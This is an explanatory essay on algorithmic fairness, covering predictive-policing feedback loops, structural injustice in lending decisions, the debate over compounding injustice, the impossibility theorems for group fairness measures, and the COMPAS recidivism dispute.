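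An institution's decisions can also affect the data it will use later. Imagine a city with two districts, North and South, that have exactly the same amount of crime. For some forgotten reason, police records list 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. The police have 100 patrols a month and divide them in proportion to recorded crime. Each patrol has a 50% chance of finding a crime and recording it. In the first month, the expected numbers of new records are

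North: 60 × 0.5 = 30

South: 40 × 0.5 = 20.

The totals are now 90 and 60, still a 60–40 split, so the police divide next month's patrols the same way. The records will keep confirming the original difference, even though every entry is true.

Now suppose the police send every patrol to whichever district has more recorded crime. From the start, North gets all 100 patrols and adds 50 records a month, while South gets no patrols and adds no records. After ten months, North has 560 records and South has 40, and anyone who looked at the records would think North had 14 times as much crime.

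This may harm the residents of North. Under the 60–40 split, the police are one and a half times as likely to catch someone who commits an offence there as someone who commits the same offence in South. If a court later uses a score based on arrests, the person from North will look like the greater risk. Movva (2021) therefore argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that researchers should read arrest data as a description of how police treat different groups, not as a fixed fact about each person.

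*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of loop mathematically, using an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their one officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting numbers and on luck, so the police never learn that the crime rates are the same. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the final share of red will usually be between 50% and 69%. If it starts with 6 red and 4 black, the final share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 86%.

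Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the very long run, the district with more crime gets all the patrols, even if an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other. But if the districts start with equal records and luck plays no part, the number of records has to grow about 70-fold before the higher-crime district's share reaches 60%. The loop can run faster when a system discards old records, as the commercial program PredPol does.

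Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Based on estimated drug use, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between it and the second-ranked area. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered themselves, it eventually sent all the patrols to the top-ranked area. When they simulated a year of patrols using PredPol itself, its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

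### Breaking the loop

Residents' reports of crime help, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. If these reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives the busiest Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, which is much closer to 56.7%. This assumes that people report crime equally readily everywhere. If residents of one area distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports will be biased too.

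The police can also correct the data for where they patrolled. In the first example, dividing the new records by each district's share of patrols gives 30/0.6 = 50 for North and 20/0.4 = 50 for South, so the false difference disappears. Ensign and colleagues do much the same by randomly discarding records, at a higher rate where patrols are more frequent. If the police kept 40% of North's new records and 60% of South's, they would have 12 from each. In the simulations, this correction brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the right allocation. The police can filter the data this way without changing the prediction software.

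The correction cannot work if one district has no patrols, because there are no discoveries to adjust. A department would have to send at least a few patrols everywhere, perhaps at random, and make sure that officers record the same behaviour in the same way. If they arrest people in North for things they ignore in South, dividing by the number of patrols will not remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered and reported crimes do not follow the true crime rate.

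The evidence that such loops occur in real police departments is much weaker than the mathematics. Ensign and colleagues relied on proofs and simulations, and Lum and Isaac simulated what would happen if Oakland used PredPol. A convincing field study would have to measure crime independently of patrols, such as by surveying victims, and compare districts before and after the police adopted the software. The loop is probably strongest for offences such as drug possession, which the police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report.

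## Similarity: which cases count as alike

Ruth could complain that the software may have been wrong about her, since she might well have stayed the year. Suppose instead that a system has good features, a valid label and undistorted records, so its prediction about each person is as accurate as possible. *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) argues that an institution can still treat people unfairly by relying on it.

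Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach start from the Like Cases Maxim, a principle that goes back to Aristotle: treat similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Philosophers widely accept it as a minimum requirement of a fair procedure. It stops a lender from approving one applicant and refusing an identical one on a whim, and it lets people know what to expect. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that the procedure an algorithm follows is often unfair in itself. Critics of algorithms often object only to the results, because they assume that software meets the requirement by applying the same formula to everyone.

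### Four mortgage applicants

Their example is an American mortgage company whose software accurately estimates each applicant's risk of default. A is a single mother with gaps in her career because she had no affordable, reliable childcare near her home or work. B and C are a couple in a formerly redlined district, where lenders used to refuse mortgages because the residents were Black or belonged to another marginalised group. The district has underfunded schools, few public amenities and a polluting highway nearby. D is just as likely to default but has suffered much less injustice of this kind, or none. To use invented numbers, if the risk is 12% in every case and the company refuses anyone above 10%, it refuses all of them.

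In Ruth's cell, one more fact might have shown that some people were more likely to stay than others. Here, everyone's true risk is 12%, so asking about childcare or the highway would not change anyone's score.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach draw a causal diagram in which structural injustice affects both the facts on a loan application, such as the zip code, and the applicant's real risk of default. The software uses those facts to predict the risk but does not represent the injustice behind both. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. For example, redlined neighbourhoods are hotter today because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so a neighbourhood's average temperature could help to predict default, even though planting trees to cool the streets would not help anyone repay a loan.

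The predictions stay accurate as long as the injustice lasts, so testing their accuracy will not reveal it. If conditions improved, the zip code would stop predicting default. Deleting race from the data leaves both arrows in place, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add that the deletion makes the effect of race on the results harder to detect.

### The argument and its weak point

Their argument has three premises.

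1. A fair procedure treats relevantly similar people alike and relevantly different people differently.
2. In an unjust society, the extent to which injustice has shaped people's circumstances is a relevant difference between them.
3. Software that ranks people by predicted risk ignores this difference, and so treats A, B and C like D.

It follows that the procedure is unfair even if every prediction is accurate.

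The example guarantees the third premise, and hardly anyone rejects the first. But the first premise doesn't specify which similarities matter, which is why the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the maxim "by itself incomplete". The company could reply that it follows the maxim because it refuses everyone with a 12% risk. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise, a claim about what justice requires. Someone could reject that claim without being inconsistent, though they may be mistaken about justice.

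Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that the maxim needs support from other principles. They hold that any plausible theory of justice will include principles for repairing past and present injustice, and that fair procedures have to serve this aim. They also point out that the same decision can affect people differently. Suppose the company refuses both Ana, a Black woman, and Betty, a white woman in a similar position. The refusal may harm Ana more because it will combine with disadvantages she faces in other parts of her life.

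### Duties of caution

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call their broader conception "Wide Procedural Justice". It requires institutions to consider injustice when they decide who is similar to whom, and people who use a system's outputs to examine them critically. A loan officer who sees "12%" and concludes without further thought that A should be refused commits what they call doxastic negligence, meaning carelessness about what one believes, even if refusal turns out to be right.

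A careful officer would consider three things:

- whether there are options besides approval and refusal, such as a different interest rate, different conditions or a referral to social services;
- how much the applicant stands to lose, and whether injustice would make a refusal worse for this applicant than for another;
- whether the officer's own biases or ignorance make any firm judgment premature.

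If the officer is reasonably certain that injustice has put one applicant at a disadvantage compared with another, that applicant should get the more lenient rate. If the officer is unsure, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach recommend suspending judgment and gathering more information where this would not invade the applicant's privacy too much. Meanwhile, they recommend following a blanket rule that gives the applicant the benefit of the doubt, since merely delaying the decision would leave the applicant without a loan.

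Injustice affects so many decisions that this much caution could stop a lender from making loans. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that efficiency counts for little when the quick decisions are unjust on a massive scale. They add that people's biases are more likely to be in line with existing injustice than contrary to it, so hasty judgments will tend to sustain it. But if loan officers have such biases, longer deliberation may also give the biases more opportunity to affect the result. (Experiments would be needed to find out whether people judge cases better than models do.) The blanket rule seems more promising because it is quick and leaves less to the officer's judgment, although it too ignores the particulars of each case.

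### Individual fairness

Computer scientists have their own version of the maxim. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly. Group fairness measures compare results across whole groups, whereas this one compares people in pairs. It needs a metric d(x, y), a number between 0 and 1 for how different x and y are with respect to the task. For a lender who only approves or refuses, the rule is

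|P(approve x) − P(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Two applicants' chances of approval may differ by no more than the applicants themselves do. Within that limit, the lender can choose whatever policy serves it best.

If the metric is the difference in default risk, the distance between A and D is zero, so they must have the same chance of a loan. If the metric also counts disadvantage and puts them 0.6 apart, the lender may give A a 60% chance and D none. Each policy satisfies the formula under its own metric, so the formula cannot settle the disagreement about the second premise.

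The formula also leaves out the half of the maxim that requires treating different cases differently. It only sets an upper limit on the distance between outcomes, based on the distance between people, although Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe it as making the two distances equivalent. A lender who refuses everyone satisfies it under any metric, however different the applicants are.

Dwork and colleagues call the metric "hypothetical", and later researchers have found it hard to supply. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company choosing two of three applicants. Two of the applicants have a year's experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. Someone has to decide whether these two are more like each other than like the third applicant, and if so, by how much. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests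 having a panel of experts score a small sample of pairs. This cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, though it can support a weaker guarantee. Experts may agree about degrees and experience, but they would probably disagree about A and D for the same reasons that philosophers do.

### Compounding injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman reaches a similar conclusion about lenders without redefining similarity. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that accurate data record. Better performance reviews will help if sexist managers underrate women, but if bad schools have left people with fewer skills, a better test will only measure the damage more precisely. She argues that treating like cases alike won't solve this second problem, because these people do differ in the trait the employer wants.

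She proposes that people have a separate moral reason to avoid compounding injustice. They compound an injustice when they base a decision on it or on its direct effects and so make its harm worse. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely to die. In another, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her. In a third, a lender refuses Darnell a mortgage because he earns little, which is a result of discrimination by employers. Darnell might be no better off if the lender looked at credit history, health or marital status instead of salary, since discrimination can affect all of these.

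Hellman does not claim that compounding injustice is always wrong. A woman may leave a partner who abuses her even if he does so because he was once abused himself. In hiring and lending, Hellman allows that the reason to avoid compounding injustice may change the decision only in close cases. A might be one of these, with a risk of 12% against a limit of 10%.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts any such wrong exists. He imagines a prison that refuses early release to people whose personality test shows a propensity to violence. One prisoner would have passed if he had not been abused as a child. But the prison would care about violent personalities even in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it owes this man only what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for his situation and as dangerous. He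 agrees that Amy's insurer is disturbing, and suggests that it seems to accept domestic abuse as just another number. A lender who would refuse a 12% risk in any society does not express that attitude.

Eidelson still objects to many accurate selections, because they preserve inequalities along lines such as race and sex. Such patterns encourage stereotypes and concentrate disadvantage in whole communities, even if they arose innocently. On his view, the lender should care about how its refusals will affect these patterns, not about how each applicant came to be a risk.

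In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen offers another explanation of Hellman's cases, which is that we have a duty to avoid further harming people who are already unjustly worse off. Suppose A's credit risk came entirely from a failed business and had nothing to do with childcare, but the lack of childcare had made her poorer in other ways. Refusing her a loan would not compound an injustice in Hellman's sense, but it would still burden someone who was already unjustly badly off. This duty is easier for a lender to apply because the lender needn't trace the cause of the risk.

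According to Eidelson, Hellman replied that her intuitions and his may simply differ. She also leaves open whether people should avoid compounding mere misfortune. If they should, and D is a credit risk because of an illness, D has much the same claim as A.

### The counterfactual test

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) try to separate cases that Hellman's principle groups together by comparing two systems for deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to locate crimes that people have just reported. If segregation and poverty have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more officers there, and innocent residents will face more stops and searches. Loi and colleagues argue that both therefore compound injustice, yet the predictive system seems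 less fair.

The proposed explanation is that the evidence depends on the injustice. Testing a piece of evidence starts with identifying the mechanism that links it to the outcome and checking whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, the next step is to imagine a similar world without the unjust part and consider whether the evidence would still be informative there. A camera would still record a robbery in a just city. Old crime records from a segregated district would probably lose much of their predictive value, because crime would no longer cluster there. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass the test, since crowds attract pickpockets anywhere.

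Evidence that fails this test may still be usable. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution when an institution uses such evidence to impose burdens, but they see the failure as an extra reason to use it to provide support. For example, if injustice has raised the risk of diabetes in a community, that is a reason to direct a prevention programme there.

The table compares their test with their interpretation of Hellman's principle. In the medical cases, a hospital limits a scarce treatment to the patients most likely to benefit.

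| Evidence | Does acting on it compound injustice? | Does it pass the counterfactual test? |
|---|---|---|
| A gene that makes a drug less effective | No | Yes |
| Diabetes, partly due to injustice, that makes a drug less effective | Yes | Yes |
| Unstable housing that makes patients miss appointments | Yes | No |
| Camera footage of a crime in a segregated district | Yes | Yes |
| Old crime records from a segregated district | Yes | No |

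A hospital can offer transport or help with housing so that the treatment works for a patient with unstable housing, but no such help will make the drug more effective in a patient with diabetes.

Hellman's principle and the test give the same result for B and C's zip code. Loi and colleagues think that zip codes predict creditworthiness because of segregation and unequal access to wealth, and that they probably wouldn't in a just world. The results differ for Aliyah, because employers in a just society would still want skilled workers. Her lack of skills therefore passes the test, even though rejecting her compounds an injustice. This is close to Eidelson's point about the personality test, although Loi and colleagues don't deny that compounding matters.

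A is harder to classify. If the lender counts her low income against her, the evidence passes the test, since people with little money struggle to repay loans in any society. If it counts her career gaps, the answer depends on why gaps predict default. The reason may be that any interruption in earnings makes repayment harder, or that a mother who lost one job for lack of childcare is likely to lose another. The second link would disappear in a society with good childcare. The test could therefore protect B and C while giving A little or no help, which is not the result Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want.

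Loi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe a world without injustice. They argue that reasonable confidence is enough, and that some questions about such a world are easy to answer, such as whether witnesses would still recognise suspects. A's career gaps suggest that ordinary lending decisions will often be less clear.

### Who should pay, and would the loan help?

Even if the cause of a risk matters morally, somebody has to bear the cost of ignoring the risk. Say the company makes $20,000 on a mortgage that the borrower repays and loses $180,000 on a default. It breaks even at a risk of 10%. At 12%, its expected result is

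0.88 × $20,000 − 0.12 × $180,000 = −$4,000.

Approving 500 applicants like A would cost the lender $2 million on average. It could recover this by charging each of 20,000 other borrowers $100 more, but some of them would move to cheaper lenders. Hellman sees the same problem for an insurer that charges abuse victims ordinary rates, and concludes that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. According to an article she cites, 42 American states have banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against domestic violence victims.

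*From fair predictions to just decisions?* usefully separates fairness, a property of the prediction, from justice, a property of the rule for allocating loans or other goods. The lender could then leave the accurate score of 12% unchanged and use a separate rule to approve some applicants at that risk. This would make the cost visible, so people could argue about who should pay it. For B and C, a public guarantee seems fairer than a charge on other borrowers, because government helped to create the injustice. Eidelson raises the difficulty that such rules usually help people near the threshold, who are seldom the worst off. Spending the $2 million on people too poor to apply for a mortgage might do more good.

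A loan can also harm the borrower. Eidelson notes that if a bank relaxes its criteria and many of the new borrowers lose their homes or go bankrupt, they may end up worse off than if it had refused them. How much this matters depends on the risk of default. At a 12% risk, about 60 of 500 borrowers would default, compared with 50 at the 10% risk the company already accepts, so the company could hardly claim to be refusing the whole group for their own good. That claim would be much more convincing at a 40% risk. A's risk also depends on the terms of the loan. A lower rate or a right to pause payments while she looks for childcare might reduce it, whereas charging her more because she is risky would make her payments harder to meet.

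### Learning the cause without asking

A lender who asked applicants about childcare, abuse or discrimination would learn a good deal about causes, but many people would resent the questions. Tang and colleagues propose measuring the conditions in which people live, such as school funding and air quality. Governments can improve these conditions, whereas a zip code only labels an area. Published indices already rank neighbourhoods by deprivation, and a lender could match such an index to the addresses it already has. To protect privacy, Tang and colleagues would keep exact addresses in restricted storage and give the model only the neighbourhood measures.

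These measures contain information that race and sex do not. Tang and colleagues found that African American women in California had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In a mix of urban and rural counties served by one health system, white women's average age at first breast cancer screening differed by over three years between rich and poor areas, although the same guideline applied to all of them.

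A lender who used race alone as a sign of injustice could miss people like A and help others who had suffered little. Tang and colleagues show how this can happen in a model of college admissions, where applicants' preparation depends only on whether they come from a rich or a poor region. If the college reserves places for minority applicants, non-minority applicants from the poor region may need higher scores than minority applicants from the rich one. The model predicts that this outcome becomes harder to avoid as the regions become more equal.

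Neighbourhood measures have the opposite weakness. If D lives on the same street as B and C, the index is the same for all three, and a lender who makes allowances for the area will make them for D as well. Hellman thinks a good reason to suspect injustice is enough, even without certainty about causes, and that the reason to avoid compounding the injustice grows stronger as it becomes more likely. A lender who accepts this could give some weight to the index, knowing that people like D will sometimes benefit too.

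## Fairness measures

Few organisations try to work out how much of a person's risk comes from injustice. They usually check a system for unfairness by comparing its results across groups, using a formula called a fairness measure. Unlike individual fairness, which compares people in pairs, most of these measures need only three facts about each person: which group they belong to, whether the system flagged them, and what happened afterwards. The usual remedy for a system that leaves out too much is therefore also an abstraction, and it often uses less information about each person than the system does.

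### Three kinds of equality

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants it expects to reoffend. An auditor who compares two groups could ask for any of these:

- Equal selection rates: the software flags the same share of each group, so P(flagged | group) is the same for both.
- Equal error rates: both groups have the same false positive rate, P(flagged | does not reoffend, group), and the same false negative rate, P(not flagged | reoffends, group).
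- Equal predictive value: a flag is right equally often in both groups, so P(reoffends | flagged, group) is the same.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring and college admissions but hard to justify for predictions of crime. Equal false positive rates and equal predictive values are easier to defend in court. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not reoffend because it is his chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge looking at a flag cares about its predictive value, the chance that it is right.

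### Why they conflict

In group 1, 50 of 100 people reoffend. The software flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In group 2, 20 of 100 people reoffend, and it flags 20, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct and the software flags 80% of the people who reoffend. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group 1 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%, and 4 of the 80 in group 2, a rate of 5%.

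Better programming alone could not equalise everything. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova shows that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The reoffenders whom the software catches make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful flags, or one for every four when flags are right 80% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of those who don't reoffend. In the example,

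Group 1: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group 2: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

If two groups have different base rates, software that flags some people correctly and others incorrectly cannot have the same predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both. More accurate predictions make the gap between the groups smaller. For example, if 50% of one group and 20% of the other reoffended, flags were right 95% of the time in both groups, and the software caught 95% of reoffenders in each, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%.

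With the software it has, the court must give up one of the equalities. It could lower group 1's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of that group's flags correct, but it would then catch only 10 of the group's 50 reoffenders. Or it could equalize both error rates by flagging 12 more people in group 2 who won't reoffend, but then only half of that group's flags would be correct. That would make 12 people worse off and nobody better off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the other group's. An auditor who looks only at the gap between the two rates would count this as an improvement.

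The conflict also affects scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. Call these two averages y and x. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

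py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimated each risk herself, without software, would face the same conflict.

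*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gets around part of the problem by requiring the scores to be calibrated but only the flags to have equal error rates. Say the court gives 32 people in group 2 a score of 0.5, and 16 of them reoffend. It gives the other 68 a score of 0.06, and 4 of them reoffend. In group 1 it gives 50 people 0.8 and 50 people 0.2. If it flags everyone who scores at least 0.5, the scores are calibrated in both groups and the error rates match. But the court equalizes the error rates by giving 12 people who won't reoffend the same score as 20 much riskier people, so those same 12 people are wrongly flagged.

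### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, an algorithm for predicting reoffending that courts in Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more out of 10, and as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years.

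| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flags that were right | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Angwin and colleagues relied on the last two rows. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and defended the score on the ground that its flags were about equally reliable for both races. Both sides described the same results. (The exact figures need some caution, since Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica had put together its two-year data.)

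Given these base rates, Northpointe could not have equalized predictive value, false positive rates and the share of reoffenders flagged across both groups. If COMPAS had had equal predictive value and flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to lower the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping predictive value equal.

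COMPAS also falls short on Northpointe's preferred measure when men are compared with women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men in the highest risk category reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Equal false positive rates also have critics. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), for example, argues that they are a poor measure of fairness. One difficulty is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrest another 100 people from group 1 for trivial offences, and the software flags none of them and none reoffends. The group's false positive rate falls from 20% (10 in 50) to about 7% (10 in 150), although nothing has changed for the people the software wrongly flagged.

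### Three explanations of the same numbers

Neither side's measure can show why the base rates differ. In the invented example, 50 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2 count as reoffenders. More people in group 1 may commit crimes, perhaps because past deprivation left them without work or a place to live. Or the groups may behave alike, and the police may catch more people in group 1. The counts are the same in each case, so the selection rates, error rates and predictive values are too.

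If policing is the cause, the measures are wrong. Suppose that 60 people in each group reoffend, and that the police catch 50 in group 1 and 20 in group 2. The software flagged only 20 people in group 2, so it missed at least 40 of the 60 reoffenders. Its actual false negative rate for that group is at least 67%, not the recorded 20%. For group 1, the actual rate is between 17% and 33%. Chouldechova acknowledges this weakness in the COMPAS data, noting that in 2015 American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

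The explanations also call for different remedies. A court could correct for uneven policing if it knew how uneven the policing was. If the cause is a lack of housing, adjusting the threshold would leave people just as likely to reoffend, and a city that wanted to reduce crime would do better to house them.

### Small-scale ideal theory

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) apply criticism of ideal theory by Mills and others to research on fair algorithms. As they describe it, a researcher imagines a fair state of affairs in which groups are equal in some respect, measures how far a system departs from it, and adjusts the system to close the gap. They call this small-scale ideal theorizing and argue that it can miss wrongs, obscure their causes, and leave open who should put them right.

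A judge who denies everyone parole, whatever the facts of the case, treats all groups equally. If denying parole counts as a flag, the judge's selection rate and false positive rate are 100% in every group, and the false negative rate is zero. The predictive values would differ between groups 1 and 2, at 50% and 20%, but only because the base rates differ. With equal base rates, the judge would pass all three tests. The prisoners would still have a serious complaint, because each had a right to a decision based on relevant facts. Fairness measures also miss unfairness between groups that nobody thought to compare, such as tall and short employees.

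Gaps in representation can have very different causes. In American higher education, Black students are underrepresented because of a history of discrimination, while Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students even though they have also faced discrimination. A measure of equal representation treats both gaps as the same kind of fault. Adjusting a system without knowing the cause of a gap can do harm. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, in which an algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their gender. It favoured applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised applicants in machine learning, including the women, who were scarcest in that subfield.

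Even a correct account of the cause may not settle who has to act. If bad schools and a biased employer both contribute to a gap in hiring, the size of the gap doesn't show how much of it the employer caused, or what the employer owes people the schools failed.

Fazelpour and Lipton argue that a decision-maker controls only its own predictions, and that the impossibility theorems show only that it cannot end every disparity at once by changing them. They therefore disagree with some people's reading of the theorems as proof that fairness is impossible. A court has to take this year's base rates as they are, but a government may be able to change later ones.

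Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they recommend starting with an actual complaint, finding out what causes the problem, and then asking who can and should change it. They admit that a model of the causes requires its own decisions about what to leave out. Building one can also take years, and courts have to decide about bail every day. Their argument is most convincing against using a measure as a target or a certificate of fairness. They note that pymetrics, the hiring company, advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of equal selection rates alone. Their argument is much weaker against using a measure to find problems, and they call many of these measures "useful diagnostics".

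### A fair loan in an unfair city

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, thinks most fairness measures are too narrow because they deal only with distribution, such as who gets loans, jobs or accurate predictions. She imagines Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's arrival has pushed up rents. Mandy's landlord evicts her to renovate, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. The company responds to public anger by helping to provide cheap loans, and makes sure the algorithm allocating them satisfies a fairness measure. It then announces that it has put social justice into practice. Mandy gets the largest loan available, but she will probably end up deep in debt because her rent and wages haven't changed.

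The example shows that distributing the wrong thing fairly may do little good. The measure may still have been useful, since an algorithm that refused loans to single mothers who could repay them would have added another injustice. Kasirzadeh accepts this and describes distributive and structural justice as complements.

Her account is more specific than Fazelpour and Lipton's about who should act. She draws on Young's later view that everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others. In Mandy's city, the company has the most power and its well-paid staff are among the privileged. The tenants have the strongest interest in change, and a union or a church might be able to organise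 them. These criteria help to identify who should be involved, but not how much of the burden each should bear.

### Measuring places as well as people

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tang and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring, but to measure structural injustice more directly through what they call social determinants. A social determinant must describe a place, institution or policy rather than a person, and social forces such as funding decisions must largely explain why it varies. If it is an average over a group of people, the group must not have been chosen by its members' characteristics. School funding per pupil and the racial makeup of a zip code area both qualify. Race does not, because it describes a person, and neither does the racial makeup of a redlined district, because officials drew such districts by race.

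An example with numbers shows how their model of college admissions works. Suppose a quarter of applicants belong to a minority, and a college has places for 20% of all applicants. It reserves enough places to admit 30% of minority applicants, which leaves room for 16.7% of the others. In the model, it applies these percentages separately in a rich region and a poor one. A minority applicant from the rich region has to be in that region's top 30%, and a non-minority applicant from the poor region has to be in that region's top 16.7%. Tang and colleagues prove that the applicant from the poor region faces the higher cut-off unless, at some score s,

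(share of rich region scoring at least s) / (share of poor region scoring at least s) ≥ 30/16.7 = 1.8.

Suppose the rich region's top 30% starts at a score of 80. If only 10% of the poor region scores 80 or more, the poor region's top 16.7% starts below 80, and the applicant from that region faces the lower cut-off. If 20% of the poor region scores 80 or more, its top 16.7% starts above 80, and she faces the higher cut-off. In the model, the harm is therefore more likely when the regions are more equal, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox.

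The paradox is less strange than it sounds, because an applicant from the poor region also has less disadvantage to overcome when the regions are nearly equal. It also depends on each region having its own cut-offs. If the college used one cut-off for each racial group, non-minority applicants from the poor region would always face the higher one. American colleges could not adopt the policy, because the Supreme Court ruled against racial quotas in 1978.

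An experiment with census data shows more directly that a remedy based on race alone can leave racial gaps among people from similarly deprived areas. Tang and colleagues adjusted a model that predicts people's incomes so that its selection rates for African American, white and Asian people were nearly equal. The largest gap fell from 14.0 percentage points to 2.5. But when they split the results by how deprived people's areas were, the gaps were 4.4 points in the least deprived areas, 8.9 in the middle and 9.8 in the most deprived. Gaps within areas can partly cancel out in the overall figure when groups are spread unevenly across areas. Adding the deprivation index to the model's inputs did not reliably reduce the gaps within areas, so an auditor would have to use the index to split the results.

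The medical evidence is weaker. It comes from about 54,000 screening mammograms at the health system with the gap in white women's screening ages. In a simulation, screening women in the poor region at the same ages as women in the rich region raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The simulation counts a detection as early whenever the first screening comes no later than the cancer, so earlier screening was almost certain to improve the result. Tang and colleagues say their results do not establish what causes the gap.

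Tang and colleagues propose Social Determinant Parity, which compares outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation or access to services. Fazelpour and Lipton could object that this is one more kind of equality, and that a gap between areas doesn't show what caused it. The measure at least draws attention to conditions that a government can change. Tang and colleagues also worry that institutions could use such data as a legal substitute for race, and advise against using it in decisions about individuals without a clear, documented justification. A lender who used a deprivation index to favour applicants from B and C's neighbourhood would need to provide such a justification.

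### What counting can reveal

Angwin and colleagues begin their article with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old whom police arrested after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together. Her case alone can't show whether COMPAS treats Black and white defendants differently. Even a careful review of each flagged defendant could miss the disparity, because about four in ten flagged defendants in each group were not arrested again. To see it, someone has to take all the defendants who were not arrested again and compare the shares of Black and white defendants COMPAS had flagged. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) uses the same records to compare Hispanic defendants with others and reports evidence of a disparate impact on Hispanics.

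A measure can do this without being a complete account of fairness, which some critics think no formula could provide. Chouldechova adds that statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals, and that human decisions may be racially biased too. If a court stopped using scores because they failed one measure, it might make worse decisions and have fewer records for checking them.

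*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that auditors choose a measure by considering what happens to the people the system flags. If a flag leads only to a second look, missed cases may matter most, so the auditor should compare false negative rates. If it leads to detention, false positive rates matter more. If a doctor will interpret the score, it needs to be calibrated. This advice is sensible if the auditor also checks how high the rates are, since a court can equalise false positive rates by detaining more people who would not have reoffended.

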